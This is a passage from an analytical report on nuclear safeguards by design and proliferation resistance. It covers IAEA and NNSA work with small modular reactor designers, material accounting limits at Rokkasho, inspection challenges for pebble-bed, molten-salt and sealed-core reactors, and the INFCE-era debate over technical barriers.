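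The fullest account of results comes from NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter from its nonproliferation office. By then, the office had helped ten American companies with safeguards and security in their designs. One company developed a security system that needs fewer full-time staff, which NNSA expects to save millions of dollars over the plant's life. Another moved some non-core systems outside the secure area after NNSA analysed the design's weak points, and NNSA also puts those savings in the millions. Several companies later hired their own safeguards and security teams. NNSA doesn't name any of the companies or give the calculations behind the savings.

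Both of these design changes concern security. For safeguards, the newsletter gives a general example: drilling a hole in a finished wall for an IAEA camera could cost more than $100,000. The figure is useful, but it is tiny beside the cost of a reactor, and even after eighteen years of American programmes, NNSA doesn't name a company that avoided the expense.

In 2026 NNSA also began offering help with proliferation resistance. For example, it could help a company adjust a reactor core to make less plutonium, ideally without hurting performance. NNSA presents all this work as a way to help American companies compete in export markets and to carry out President Trump's executive orders on nuclear energy. The commercial argument is sensible because a foreign customer with a comprehensive safeguards agreement will need a reactor that inspectors can verify, but it also gives NNSA a reason to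 present its results favourably.

### The IAEA's task on small modular reactors

The IAEA had difficulty starting conversations with designers. Many are competing private companies, and approaching one might look like favouring it. Many also worry about showing the agency commercial secrets. With large reactors, the agency could usually wait for a state's formal declaration, since construction took about a decade and the technology was familiar. Whitlock, Newton and Lee, all from the IAEA, argue in *Safeguards by Design: Preparing for Small Modular Reactors* that it can't count on either with small reactors. Almost a hundred designs are under development, many of them novel and quicker to build.

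In 2018 the IAEA set up a task on small modular reactors within its Member State Support Programmes, through which governments voluntarily contribute money, equipment and expertise on top of the agency's regular budget. Each government that accepts the task brings in a designer. Whitlock and colleagues list nine programmes that had joined: Belgium, Canada, China, Finland, France, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A tenth has since joined. Five of the nine are nuclear-weapon states, where designers would otherwise have little reason to meet the IAEA before a foreign customer orders a reactor. Their designs include floating plants, microreactors, molten-salt reactors and pebble-bed reactors.

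The intended product is a *safeguards technical report*, which the designer and the IAEA write together about one technology. *Implementation of the Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors*, by Moon and Lim, describes the process in South Korea. The designer first fills in a draft of the IAEA's design information questionnaire. The IAEA and the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC), which supports the national regulator, comment on the draft. The designer then revises it, and the finished questionnaire is attached to the technical report.

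The report covers the reactor's main features, the routes nuclear material takes, and the entrances and transport equipment for large components, since fuel might leave the same way. If the designer hopes to export the reactor, the report also sets out the legal responsibilities of the exporting and importing states.

The agency keeps the report internal, as a reference for its inspectors. If a state later declares that it will build the reactor, the IAEA can start from the report when it develops a safeguards approach. The state must still submit its own design information, and the IAEA must still decide how to inspect that plant. The technical report doesn't certify the reactor as safe from diversion, but it may help the designer and the agency spot a feature worth changing or a need for a new instrument.

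### SMART100

SMART100 is a pressurised water reactor from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) with its steam generators inside the reactor vessel. It produces about 110 megawatts of electricity and runs for three years between refuellings. KAERI has tried for years to export it and hopes Saudi Arabia will be the first customer. By late 2020, KAERI had sent the IAEA a draft questionnaire and revised it once.

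KAERI announced the technical report in 2025, with formal submission planned for later that year. The World Nuclear News article quotes Jae Sung Lee, the IAEA officer in charge of the task, as pleased to begin the internal process of finalising the report "submitted by the Republic of Korea", so the IAEA seems to have had at least a draft by then. Lee called it the task's first output of its kind, seven years after the task began. Neither KAERI nor the IAEA appears to have announced a finished report since, but such reports are internal, so the agency could have completed its review without publishing anything.

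KAERI says SMART100 will have international "recognition" for both safety and safeguards. That claim is too strong, because the report's purpose is to help the IAEA prepare. The process may also have come too late to influence the design much. South Korea's regulator approved the original SMART in 2012, well before the IAEA's task existed. KAERI and its partners applied for approval of SMART100 in December 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean SMR design approved by regulator*, and received it in 2024, before the technical report was ready. KAERI's public accounts of the work don't identify any feature that it changed for inspectors. The exercise may well save the IAEA time if somebody orders the reactor, but it looks more like good preparation for inspecting a mature design than safeguards by design in the full sense.

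South Korea's next small reactor, the i-SMR, would be a better test of safeguards by design. Its developers expected to apply for design approval around 2026. *Safeguards-by-Design for the Development of Next-Generation Reactors* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) identifies several problems that designers could still address. One is that uranium-235 could end up spread unevenly through the core, because the i-SMR would absorb neutrons using only control rods and solid absorbers in the fuel, without the boron that most pressurised water reactors have dissolved in their cooling water. Inspectors' radiation instruments might then give misleading readings, because their calibration assumes more uniform fuel. The paper doesn't calculate how large the error would be, so it may be manageable.

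The layout is a more straightforward concern because several i-SMR modules would share fuel handling and storage. Inspectors would have to follow fuel from different reactors through the same rooms, with less space for their equipment. Kim and colleagues suggest putting the most precise instruments on the shared routes and only essential equipment in each module. They also want licensing to require ports for surveillance equipment, mounting points and data connections, along with early consultation with the IAEA. Heo and Yoo, also from KINAC, propose using existing rules or amending the law to bring safeguards into licensing, with penalties for companies that fail to disclose design changes.

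### Designs that changed

The best-documented changes come from projects outside these programmes. Besides CANDU and Rokkasho, Lockwood and colleagues describe MELOX, a French plant that makes fuel from uranium and plutonium oxides. Safeguards inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, worked with the operator during construction. They learned the production process in detail and arranged to use some of the operator's equipment and data. A representative of AREVA, the French nuclear company, said the arrangement met Euratom's objectives without reducing output. URENCO resisted untested monitoring devices but advised keeping unrelated equipment out of centrifuge halls, which shortens inspectors' routes.

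There is no comparable public case of a national programme getting a specific safeguards feature added to a named reactor. Some may exist behind non-disclosure agreements or in the IAEA's internal reports, but NNSA had a good opportunity to describe one anonymously in 2026, as it did for security, and chose not to. Most likely, the programmes have taught designers a lot about safeguards but led to fairly few design changes for inspectors. The inspectors at MELOX were dealing with a plant under construction, whereas many of the companies in today's programmes are still looking for their first customer and can easily put off decisions about cameras or seals.

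Since July 2025, a European Union regulation has required developers of new or modified plants to take Euratom's safeguards into account at the design stage and to give the European Commission detailed information. Abravito's *Newcleo submits its SMR design to Euratom for safeguards assessment* reports that Newcleo, a company based in France, has submitted the design of its lead-cooled fast reactor under this regulation. The submission only starts the review, so it is too early to know whether Euratom will ask for changes to the reactor.

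## Advanced reactors whose fuel inspectors cannot count

Newcleo's reactor would sit in molten lead, which is opaque, so Euratom's inspectors could not look down into the core and count the fuel assemblies. Reactors cooled by liquid sodium have the same problem. The IAEA suggests inspectors could use the operator's viewing equipment, if they can find a way to prove the pictures are genuine. Other new designs are even harder to inspect. Their fuel may be hundreds of thousands of near-identical balls, or a hot liquid, or it may be sealed in the core at the factory and stay sealed for years.

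The *safeguardability* of these reactors is how easily inspectors can verify them effectively at acceptable cost. It has no unit or pass mark, and it can change for a given plant as instruments improve. The CANDU reactor became much more safeguardable once Canada had developed counters for its fuel bundles.

An ordinary light water reactor is well suited to safeguards because it is an *item facility*, with all its nuclear material in countable assemblies. For reactors without them, the best available guide is inspectors' experience in plants that handle powders and liquids.

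### The material balance

For each material balance area, the operator compares the material that should be present with the material that is:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF is material unaccounted for. PB and PE are the physical inventories at the beginning and end of the period, X is everything that came in, and Y is everything that went out. The part in brackets is the book inventory, so a positive MUF means there is less material than the books show.

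Each of the four terms has a measurement error, so the balance would scatter around zero even if no material were taken. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the square root of the total is the standard error of the balance, σ. Inspectors must then decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real losses but also leads to more false accusations against honest operators.

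Guidelines from the 1970s allow a 5% false alarm rate and call for a detection probability of 90 to 95%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an alarm threshold of 1.645σ gives that false alarm rate. The true loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645σ to trigger the alarm 95% of the time. The smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect is therefore 3.29σ.

### A one per cent error at Rokkasho

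The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Machines cut the fuel into short pieces, hot nitric acid dissolves it, and the solution goes through a centrifuge into the *input accountability tank*. There the operator measures the volume and takes samples, which gives the first accurate figure for the plutonium entering the process. Solvents then separate the uranium and plutonium from the fission products and from each other. The plant mixes some of the uranium back into the plutonium and makes an oxide powder that is about half plutonium.

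*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) revisits a calculation that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1990. Miller multiplied 3.29 by the relative measurement error and by the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakings. With one stocktaking a year and a 1% error, then the IAEA's international standard, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg. That is more than 30 significant quantities, whereas the IAEA's goal at such a plant is to detect the loss of one. These figures imply that the plant would process about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, with a measurement error (σ) of about 75 kg.

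On these figures, losing one significant quantity (8 kg) would barely change the odds of an alarm. That is about a tenth of σ, so the alarm would go off in about 6% of years with such a loss and 5% of years with no loss. To detect 8 kg reliably from an annual balance, the operator would have to measure to about 0.03%, which is thirty times better.

Miller's figure is somewhat pessimistic because it treats the 1% as an error in the whole year's flow. This is right for a bias, such as a badly calibrated tank that reads slightly high every time, but random errors partly cancel. Over a hundred independent batches, a random error of 1% in each would shrink to 0.1% of the total, and the detectable loss would fall to about 25 kg. That is still three significant quantities, and a real plant has both kinds of error.

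The error grows with the flow, so one remedy is to draw up the balance more often. The table repeats Miller's calculation for shorter periods, assuming for simplicity that the plant runs at a constant rate all year and that only the flow measurements have errors.

| Time between balances | Plutonium processed | σ with a 1% error | Smallest loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 7,480 kg | 75 kg | 246 kg |
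| One month | 620 kg | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| Ten days | 205 kg | 2 kg | 7 kg |

Only the ten-day balance gets below 8 kg. The IAEA seems to have reached a similar conclusion. According to *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007), the 30-day balances the agency had used at earlier plants did not look sensitive enough for Rokkasho, so it moved to one every seven to ten days.

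The real plant cannot quite match the figures in the table. It doesn't run all year, so more plutonium flows on each working day. Every balance also includes the error in measuring whatever is inside the equipment at that moment, and this error does not shrink when the period gets shorter. Slow diversion remains a problem. Eight kilograms diverted evenly over a year comes to about 220 g in each ten-day period, roughly a tenth of σ. Inspectors could add up the balances for the whole year, but the errors would add up too.

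### What Japan and the IAEA built

The IAEA began working on Rokkasho in 1987, about nine years before construction started. From 1988 to 1992, an international forum called LASCAR, largely funded by Japan, brought together more than 50 specialists to discuss safeguards for large reprocessing plants. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, report that the forum accepted that the available measurements were statistically unable to detect the loss of one significant quantity in time. The IAEA therefore centred its approach on continuously monitoring the process.

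Instruments track the solution in 92 vessels. When solution leaves one tank, a corresponding amount should arrive in another, and any shortfall needs an explanation. This monitoring checks whether the plant is running as the operator declared, and can reveal an unusual transfer even when the annual balance is too imprecise to show one. Neutron detectors also estimate how much plutonium is in the powder-making equipment. The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, which produce around 2 gigabytes of data a day. Inspectors take samples about every ten days and analyse them in an on-site laboratory instead of shipping them to Austria.

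Starting early on safeguards did not prevent expensive mistakes at Rokkasho, although the plant is often presented as a model of safeguards by design. The operator's contracts made design changes very difficult, and the IAEA could not yet say in detail what it needed. Many of the instruments that the operator, the state and the agency were to share had little protection against falsified data, so better protection had to be added later. The agency also started too late on its system for collecting and checking the data.

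Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, explain that the Japanese built an exact copy of the input accountability tank at a demonstration facility before installing the real one. The tank's level gauge blows air through tubes that dip into the liquid and measures the pressure. Engineers had put sheaths around the tubes to keep them steady. During commissioning, air collected under the sheaths and distorted the readings, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away "at great cost and time". Early consultation was valuable because it gave the IAEA years to prepare, but it was less useful for changing the plant while the agency didn't know what to ask for.

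Several uncertainties remained. The monitors in the tanks measure volume and density but not the concentration of plutonium, so inspectors still depend on samples, and the sampling system can serve only a few vessels at once. Nobody can directly measure the material held up in pipes, pumps and evaporators, so the operator built a scale model of part of the process to help estimate it. For waste, the instruments count neutrons from curium-244, and the amount of plutonium is estimated from the ratio between the two elements. Durst and colleagues doubted that this ratio stays constant through the process.

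Held-up material caused serious trouble at a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel. By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. According to Lyman, the operator had worked with Los Alamos on an instrument that measured the powder stuck inside the glove boxes, but its overall uncertainty was about 15%. That is about 10 kg out of 69 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The operator eventually spent $100 million on removing and cleaning the old glove boxes and installing new ones, and got the material unaccounted for below 10 kg. Another instrument, for plutonium scrap, worked well on clean material, but its precision on heavily contaminated scrap was only 10 to 50%, compared with an international standard of 4%.

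Frequent accounting can also fail for ordinary reasons. In 2001 the operator of the British Thorp reprocessing plant and Euratom described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational, a claim Lyman calls a bluff. A few years later a feed pipe to one of Thorp's accountancy tanks leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The first warning came from the safeguards department rather than the safety instruments, but only after eight months. Rokkasho's tank monitoring ought to catch a loss like this much sooner, provided that somebody looks at the data. In 2007 inspectors still had to evaluate a lot of it by hand.

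Nobody has been able to test the system at full commercial scale. Rokkasho first handled spent fuel in 2006, but nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reports that its completion has been repeatedly postponed.

### Pebble beds

The fuel in a pebble-bed reactor is countable, but there are an enormous number of pieces and they keep moving. Each pebble is a graphite ball 6 cm across containing thousands of tiny coated grains of uranium fuel. Pebbles enter at the top of the core, sink slowly and come out at the bottom while the reactor is running. The operator checks how much of the fuel in each one has been used, then returns it to the core or sends it to storage.

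The largest pebble-bed plant in operation is the HTR-PM at Shidao Bay in China, which entered commercial service in December 2023. It has two reactors with about 420,000 pebbles each. A fresh pebble contains about 7 g of uranium, enriched to roughly 8.5%, and a spent one contains very roughly a tenth of a gram of plutonium. A significant quantity of plutonium would therefore require about 80,000 spent pebbles, weighing some 16 tonnes. Lyman estimates that it would require about two spent fuel assemblies from a pressurised water reactor. Obtaining 75 kg of uranium-235 would require about 126,000 fresh pebbles.

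Inspectors at a pebble bed reactor could tolerate fairly large counting errors, because each pebble contains very little plutonium. At full power, each reactor discharges about 400 spent pebbles a day, or some 145,000 a year, containing around 15 kg of plutonium in total. If a counter missed 1% of them over a year, about 1,500 pebbles would be unaccounted for, containing 150 g of plutonium. That is about a fiftieth of a significant quantity, whereas the same 1% error at Rokkasho comes to 75 kg.

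Identifying the pebbles is harder than counting them. The IAEA expects to install flow monitors on the pipes between the core and the storage vessels. These would have to distinguish spent pebbles from fresh, partly used and damaged ones, and from the plain graphite balls that some designs also use. Otherwise a state could replace fuel pebbles with dummies without changing the total, or pass undeclared material through the core in pebbles of its own. The agency calls pebbles "semi-distinguishable", so the monitors have to identify them mainly by their radiation. With thousands of pebbles going past every day, how often a monitor misidentifies them probably matters more than how often it miscounts them. Pebbles are also easier to hide than a fuel assembly 4 metres long, although a state would need far more of them.

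The core and the spent fuel vessels are too radioactive for inspectors to work beside, so the IAEA may put seals and cameras on the hatches into those areas. An unbroken seal doesn't show what is in the vessel, and it is useless if there is another way in. Inspectors therefore need to check the building against the drawings especially carefully during construction, because they may never be able to enter some of the rooms again.

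Fresh fuel is simpler, because inspectors can measure the drums with instruments they already use for ordinary uranium fuel, then seal the drums and the hopper that feeds the reactor. Most of these measuring systems need only 2 square metres of floor space.

The worst case may be a failed seal or camera on a large storage vessel. If this happened at a light water reactor, inspectors could re-examine the assemblies in the pond from the crane. With a vessel full of loose pebbles, the operator might have to run tens of thousands of them past a monitor so that inspectors could verify them again. For reactors that refuel while running, the IAEA suggests dividing sealed storage into smaller parts so that one failure affects less fuel. A pebble-bed designer could do the same.

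### Fuel dissolved in molten salt

The term "molten salt reactor" covers two different types of reactor. Hermes, which the American company Kairos Power is building in Tennessee, uses salt only as a coolant. Its fuel is in pebbles, which inspectors could still count. In the other type, the liquid-fuelled reactor, the uranium, plutonium or thorium is dissolved in the salt, and pumps move the salt through the core and then through a heat exchanger. China has been running a small experimental liquid-fuelled reactor, the TMSR-LF1 in Gansu province, since 2023.

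Under the IAEA's reactor guide, liquid-fuelled reactors cannot be treated as item facilities. The IAEA expects them to need flow monitors, seals, cameras, sampling and more accurate measurements, and noted in 2014 that most of this instrumentation did not exist yet.

The material balance also needs two more terms:

MUF = (PB + X − Y + G − L) − PE

G is the material that the reactor generates, such as plutonium from uranium-238, and L is the material it uses up. Nobody can measure either directly in a running reactor, so the operator has to calculate both from its power history and a model of its physics. Any error in the model will look like missing or surplus material. Batani (2026), in a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, concludes that such reactors will always show some material unaccounted for, and that a slow loss in one direction could go unnoticed.

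Operators of ordinary reactors also calculate how much plutonium they make, but an error does little harm there because the plutonium stays inside a numbered assembly. The error shows up later, when a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and compares its measurement with the reactor's figure. At Japan's Tokai plant, this difference had added up to 206 kg by January 2003, nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed since 1977. Japan later attributed all but 59 kg to waste, cladding and radioactive decay, though Lyman doubts that anyone could have known those amounts so precisely. With liquid fuel, such discrepancies would appear in the reactor's own accounts while it was still running.

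The problem grows with the amount of material in the salt. If a reactor held a tonne of plutonium and the operator could measure it to 1%, the error in a single stocktaking would be 10 kg, more than a significant quantity (8 kg for plutonium). A small experimental reactor holds much less material, so the problem is much smaller. Low enriched uranium also poses less of a problem because its threshold is 75 kg of uranium-235, but the 8 kg threshold still applies to the plutonium that builds up in the salt.

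Even 1% may be optimistic. In 2007, Durst and colleagues wrote that a way to measure the plutonium in ordinary reprocessing solutions to 1% without taking samples still had to be developed. Salt is harder to work with because it is very hot and corrosive, and laboratories have less experience of analysing it. A sample is also useful only if it represents all the fuel, some of which may be in drain tanks, stuck in pipes and filters, or frozen. Whitlock and colleagues also mention storing irradiated fuel after letting it solidify again, which could leave inspectors with containers of radioactive salt and no assemblies to identify.

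Some designs leave the salt in the reactor for years and only top it up. Others clean it chemically on the site to remove fission products, which in effect puts a processing plant beside the reactor. This avoids transporting nuclear material between sites, which the IAEA counts as a major advantage. But if the operator cannot easily show that the reactor and the processing plant are separate, the agency would inspect both more intrusively. Designers can make this easier to show by putting the processing behind its own walls, with as few connecting pipes as possible.

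As at Rokkasho, inspectors would probably have to compensate for weak accounting by watching the process. They could monitor the pumps and tank levels, and put radiation detectors on every route by which salt could leave. A reactor that keeps its salt in a closed loop with few openings should therefore be easier to safeguard than one with continuous processing, even if the measurement error is the same. Batani has also produced a tool that adapts existing criteria to assess the safeguardability of liquid-fuelled designs. It may help designers find problems early, though they would still need instruments that can survive in the salt.

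### Sealed cores and spare reactivity

A sealed core has ordinary, countable fuel that inspectors can't see. At a light water reactor, the most they can lose is the knowledge gained since the last refuelling. When a core stays closed for many years, their knowledge of the fuel depends on one verification at the start and on the seals since then. If those seals failed halfway through, verifying the fuel again would require opening a vessel designed to stay shut. Adding a second seal that works differently would reduce this risk at little cost. The IAEA already describes pairing a copper-brass seal with an electronic one for ordinary cores.

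Long-lived cores create another difficulty. They start with spare *reactivity*, meaning more fuel than they need to keep the chain reaction going, because otherwise the reactor would stop long before the planned end of its life. Designers offset the surplus with burnable absorbers, materials that soak up neutrons and gradually disappear as the fuel is used. But uranium secretly placed in the core to make plutonium would also soak up neutrons. According to the IAEA, the absorbers and the hidden uranium could look much the same to an outside observer, and the core might tolerate the extra uranium without a noticeable change in the readings that inspectors can monitor.

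Measuring the reactor's power more precisely would not necessarily solve this. The IAEA's remedy is to make it physically impossible to put anything into the core or take anything out, and to let inspectors confirm this before the reactor starts. Seals and cameras would then only have to show that nobody has changed the arrangement. This is safeguards by design in the strict sense, because a convenient access port would be hard to correct once the reactor was running.

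### Fuel loaded in a nuclear-weapon state

A core sealed in a nuclear-weapon state may reach the importing country before any inspector has seen the fuel. Russia's floating power plant, the Akademik Lomonosov, shows how such a reactor might be supplied. Workers loaded its fuel in Murmansk before tugs took the plant to Pevek in the Arctic, where it has produced electricity since 2019. Both ports are in Russia, so the journey raised no question under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but exporting such a plant to a non-nuclear-weapon state would.

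Whitlock and colleagues conclude that the agency would need to verify the design in the supplier's country and seal the core before shipping, which might take negotiations between several states. Williams (2023), in *Systems Engineering for International Nuclear Safeguards*, adds that design information may go missing, "physically or in translation", on its way from the supplier to the host. The same problem could arise if the used core went back to the supplier. The host's accounts would then begin and end with a foreign company's figures, and inspectors might not have measured the fuel at either point.

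Remote sites make matters worse, because an inspector who needs a chartered aircraft to reach a reactor can hardly arrive unannounced. *Safeguards considerations for SMR fuel cycles* (Swan, 2022) lists the loss of unannounced inspections as a deterrent among the problems with new reactors. A small reactor also gives off little heat, so inspectors may not be able to tell from satellite data whether it is running. The IAEA suggests looking for indirect signs, such as lights in a village that has no other source of power.

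Instruments that send their data to the IAEA could replace some visits, but many remote places lack a fast and reliable connection. Output is also harder to monitor if a reactor heats homes and desalinates water as well as producing electricity, because inspectors need to measure all three to work out its power. A fleet of small reactors spread over a large area would need many sets of equipment, each monitoring a fairly small amount of fuel.

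The IAEA has had few chances to practise safeguarding advanced reactors. The reactors at Shidao Bay and Pevek and in Gansu and Tennessee are all in nuclear-weapon states, and Whitlock and colleagues note that few of the novel reactor concepts have been under significant international safeguards. Swan points out that even prototypes are subject to safeguards in states with comprehensive agreements. A company that builds its first reactor in one of those states will therefore give inspectors much of their practical experience.

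The IAEA could learn earlier if supplier states offered their factories and first reactors for inspection. Listing them should not be very difficult, since the United States already had over 280 nuclear facilities on its list in 2007. But the agency would have to select them for inspection and pay for the inspections from a budget that must also cover plants in states where it has a duty to inspect.

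## Intrinsic and extrinsic barriers to proliferation

Inspectors could tolerate larger measurement errors and longer gaps between visits if the material in a plant were of little use for weapons. Engineers and governments have pursued this idea on and off since the 1970s. But the state under inspection also owns the plant, and it can alter both the plant and the material.

The IAEA's definition of proliferation resistance covers only diversion, undeclared production and misuse "by States". The National Academies' *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011) points out that this wording excludes thieves and terrorists. A feature that stops only a thief is therefore a security measure rather than a form of proliferation resistance.

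*Intrinsic* barriers lie in the physics or engineering, such as fuel too dilute for a weapon or a reactor vessel with no convenient hatch. *Extrinsic* barriers lie in institutions, such as inspections, export controls or a contract to send spent fuel back to the supplier. The two overlap. *Assessing a Proliferation Resistance Methodology*, by Arno, Brunett and colleagues, reports that the IAEA counts among intrinsic features "those that facilitate the implementation of extrinsic measures". A bracket for a seal is therefore intrinsic, even though it does nothing until an inspector uses it. Much of safeguards by design falls into this overlap. For any particular feature, it is more useful to ask whether it would still slow the state down if the inspectors left, as dilute fuel would but the bracket wouldn't.

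### The case for barriers in the design

The argument for intrinsic barriers starts from the claim that designers can make nuclear material less useful or harder to reach. Research reactors are probably the best evidence for this. Many used to run on highly enriched uranium, and the UK National Nuclear Laboratory's *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* reports that most have switched to lower enrichments under American pressure. A state that diverted their fresh fuel today would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

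The laboratory accepts, however, that no fission system is completely proliferation resistant, and that a state with enough weapons expertise could make a weapon from poor material. (Whether this is true of the mixture of plutonium isotopes in ordinary spent fuel has long been disputed.) Supporters can reply that a barrier only has to delay a weapons programme. A six-month delay gives inspectors more time to notice the programme and other governments more time to respond. This is a good reply as long as someone is monitoring the state.

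Supporters also say that an intrinsic barrier binds the state that owns the plant, because withdrawing from a treaty does not change the physics of its fuel. The state can, however, rebuild the plant. One proposal from the 1970s was *co-processing*, in which a reprocessing plant always leaves some uranium mixed with the plutonium, so that it never produces pure plutonium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Proliferation and Civilian Nuclear Power* (1980) found that this would make theft considerably less attractive, but that the operator could easily modify the plant to produce pure plutonium. It added that if an agreement prohibited pure plutonium in such a plant, IAEA inspectors who found any there would have evidence of a violation. Co-processing would therefore still depend on inspections to detect a violation by the state.

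A state can also bypass civil plants. Kemp argues that the basic gas centrifuge, which dates from the 1960s, is within reach of nearly all states without foreign help. If so, a barrier inside a power reactor may send a determined government elsewhere. The Department of Energy noted in 1980 that every weapons programme up to then had used material and plants outside international safeguards. It still thought civil plants worth protecting, because some governments might not take an easier route elsewhere. Its example was Pakistan, whose former leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had reportedly meant to get a weapons capability from a safeguarded reprocessing plant. Pakistan turned to a secret enrichment plant, so the example also supports the argument that a determined government can go around barriers in civil plants.

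The last claim is that an intrinsic barrier lasts as long as the plant and its waste. This is true of a thick wall or a missing hatch unless someone drills an opening, but it is less true of radiation, the best-known barrier.

### The radiation of spent fuel

Spent fuel is hard to steal. An assembly from a light water reactor weighs hundreds of kilograms, and its fission products give off so much penetrating radiation that anyone handling it needs heavy shielding and remote-controlled tools. A thief would still have to separate the plutonium chemically. The UK National Nuclear Laboratory considers that the bulk, chemistry and radiation together give spent fuel a degree of self-protection.

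A state can solve these problems with a shielded reprocessing plant. The IAEA's planning figures roughly indicate how long the barrier would then delay it. For planning, the IAEA assumes that turning plutonium into weapon parts takes one to three months if the plutonium is in spent fuel, and one to three weeks if it is plutonium oxide.

In the 1970s some engineers wanted to give fresh plutonium fuel similar protection. A reprocessing plant could leave some fission products in the plutonium or add a strong radioactive source (*spiking*), or the operator could irradiate the finished fuel briefly before delivering it. The U.S. Department of Energy concluded that none of these measures would do much against a sudden diversion by a state that had a reprocessing plant. Such a state could easily stop adding the radioactive source, for example. But if a state had to build a plant first, the radiation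 could delay it by many months.

How long the protection lasts depends on the source of the radiation. The fission products that a plant could most practically leave in fresh fuel have half-lives of about a year, so only about 3% would remain after five years. The department judged the method useful for less than about five years. It estimated that ordinary spent fuel, by contrast, still gives off as much radiation 100 to 150 years after leaving the reactor as the proposed barriers would have provided. But plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so old spent fuel slowly becomes easier to exploit while most of its plutonium remains. Guards and inspectors would have to compensate for the declining radiation.

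Radiation also interferes with inspection. The department expected a radiation barrier throughout a reprocessing plant to seriously complicate material accounting and to stop some of the safeguards instruments then under development in the United States from working. Accounting at a plant as large as Rokkasho has no margin for further error. The department thought most of the radiation barriers might still help somewhat against secret diversion by a state. Even so, spiking seems to do safeguards more harm than good, because it mainly stops thieves and makes the host state harder to check.

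### Uranium-233 mixed with uranium-238

Reactors that use thorium produce uranium-233, which the IAEA treats much like plutonium. Unlike plutonium, it can be *denatured*, or diluted with uranium-238 until it is no longer directly usable in a weapon. Chemical processing can't separate the two because both are uranium, so anyone who wanted to use the mixture in a weapon would have to enrich it, as they would ordinary reactor fuel.

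Lovins (1979) argued in *Thorium Cycles and Proliferation* that denatured fuel was not the technical fix some people had seen in it in the mid-1970s. Lovins represented Friends of the Earth in Britain and also opposed plutonium fuel, so the argument was not an attempt to promote a rival fuel. Lovins pointed out that denatured fuel would need far less enrichment than natural uranium to become usable in weapons. The barrier therefore depends on enrichment staying difficult, and Kemp's work on centrifuges suggests that it hasn't.

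The dilution also brings back the proliferation risk it was meant to avoid, because the added uranium-238 would leave plutonium in the spent fuel alongside the uranium-233. Inspectors would have to watch this spent fuel as closely as any other. Reusing the uranium-233 requires reprocessing, whereas ordinary spent uranium fuel can go straight into storage. Supporters proposed putting the reprocessing plants at a few sites under international control and sending only denatured fuel to reactors elsewhere. Much of the protection would then come from international control, an extrinsic measure.

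Uranium-233 also comes with traces of uranium-232, whose decay products emit strong gamma radiation, but the U.S. Department of Energy concluded that this does not effectively protect the material from misuse. Lovins judged thorium fuel cycles to be probably easier to safeguard than plutonium ones, but harder than using uranium once and storing it. That seems about right. Denaturing offers some protection in a country with no enrichment plant, but less where the government could build one.

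### The fuel-cycle reviews of 1977 to 1980

Two large reviews examined these proposals. President Carter called for the first, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), in April 1977, out of concern that the spread of civil nuclear power would help more states get nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA's *INFCE summary volume* (1980), 40 countries and four international organisations attended the founding conference that October. Eight working groups then studied topics from uranium supplies to waste, and finished in February 1980. Meanwhile, the United States ran the second review, which included more than 50 studies by laboratories, companies and universities and is summarised in a 1980 Department of Energy report.

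INFCE considered co-processing, spiking, denaturing and several other technical measures. Hanrahan (1980), in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that these had "a powerful influence on reducing the risk of theft" but only a limited one on proliferation. Safeguards mattered more than these measures, and institutional arrangements, such as multinational reprocessing plants or an international plutonium store, could too. The American review similarly found that all nine measures it compared for plants that recycle plutonium improved protection against thieves, but that spiking and leaving fission products in the fuel made IAEA safeguards worse.

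Both sides in the argument over reprocessing used INFCE's results. The European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) said that they largely justified Europe's policy of keeping plutonium recycling open, and that the American search for radically new fuel cycles was unlikely to produce what its supporters hoped for. Hanrahan wrote partly to help the American regulators answer people who claimed that the United States had endorsed reprocessing. Yet the Commission ranked technical measures below institutional measures and safeguards, and so did Hanrahan's summary. This agreement is more convincing because the Commission and Hanrahan wanted such different things from the review. Farinelli also concluded that worthwhile measures would probably be institutional, with technology making them more effective.

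The Commission concluded that no fuel cycle was free of risk and none was incompatible with non-proliferation, so countries should be free to choose. The Americans replied that recycling plutonium was vulnerable to a wide range of threats, while using uranium once was vulnerable only to the most sophisticated ones. The American view seems better supported. INFCE found that add-on measures do little to stop a state, but that doesn't mean all fuel cycles are equally risky. The most effective intrinsic barrier in either review was to leave the plutonium in the spent fuel, which requires no new technology but does require a government to be willing to do without reprocessing.

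The U.S. Department of Energy also said that many of the technical measures were part of a plant's layout or process and so were hard to add to an existing plant, which favours early design.

### Acton's objection

By 2009 proliferation-resistant technology was popular again, and James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attacked the idea in *The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology* (Acton, 2009). He borrowed an argument that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made about population growth in 1968, that a technical solution cannot solve a political problem. Acton argued that governments want nuclear weapons for political reasons, and that a new kind of fuel doesn't remove those reasons.

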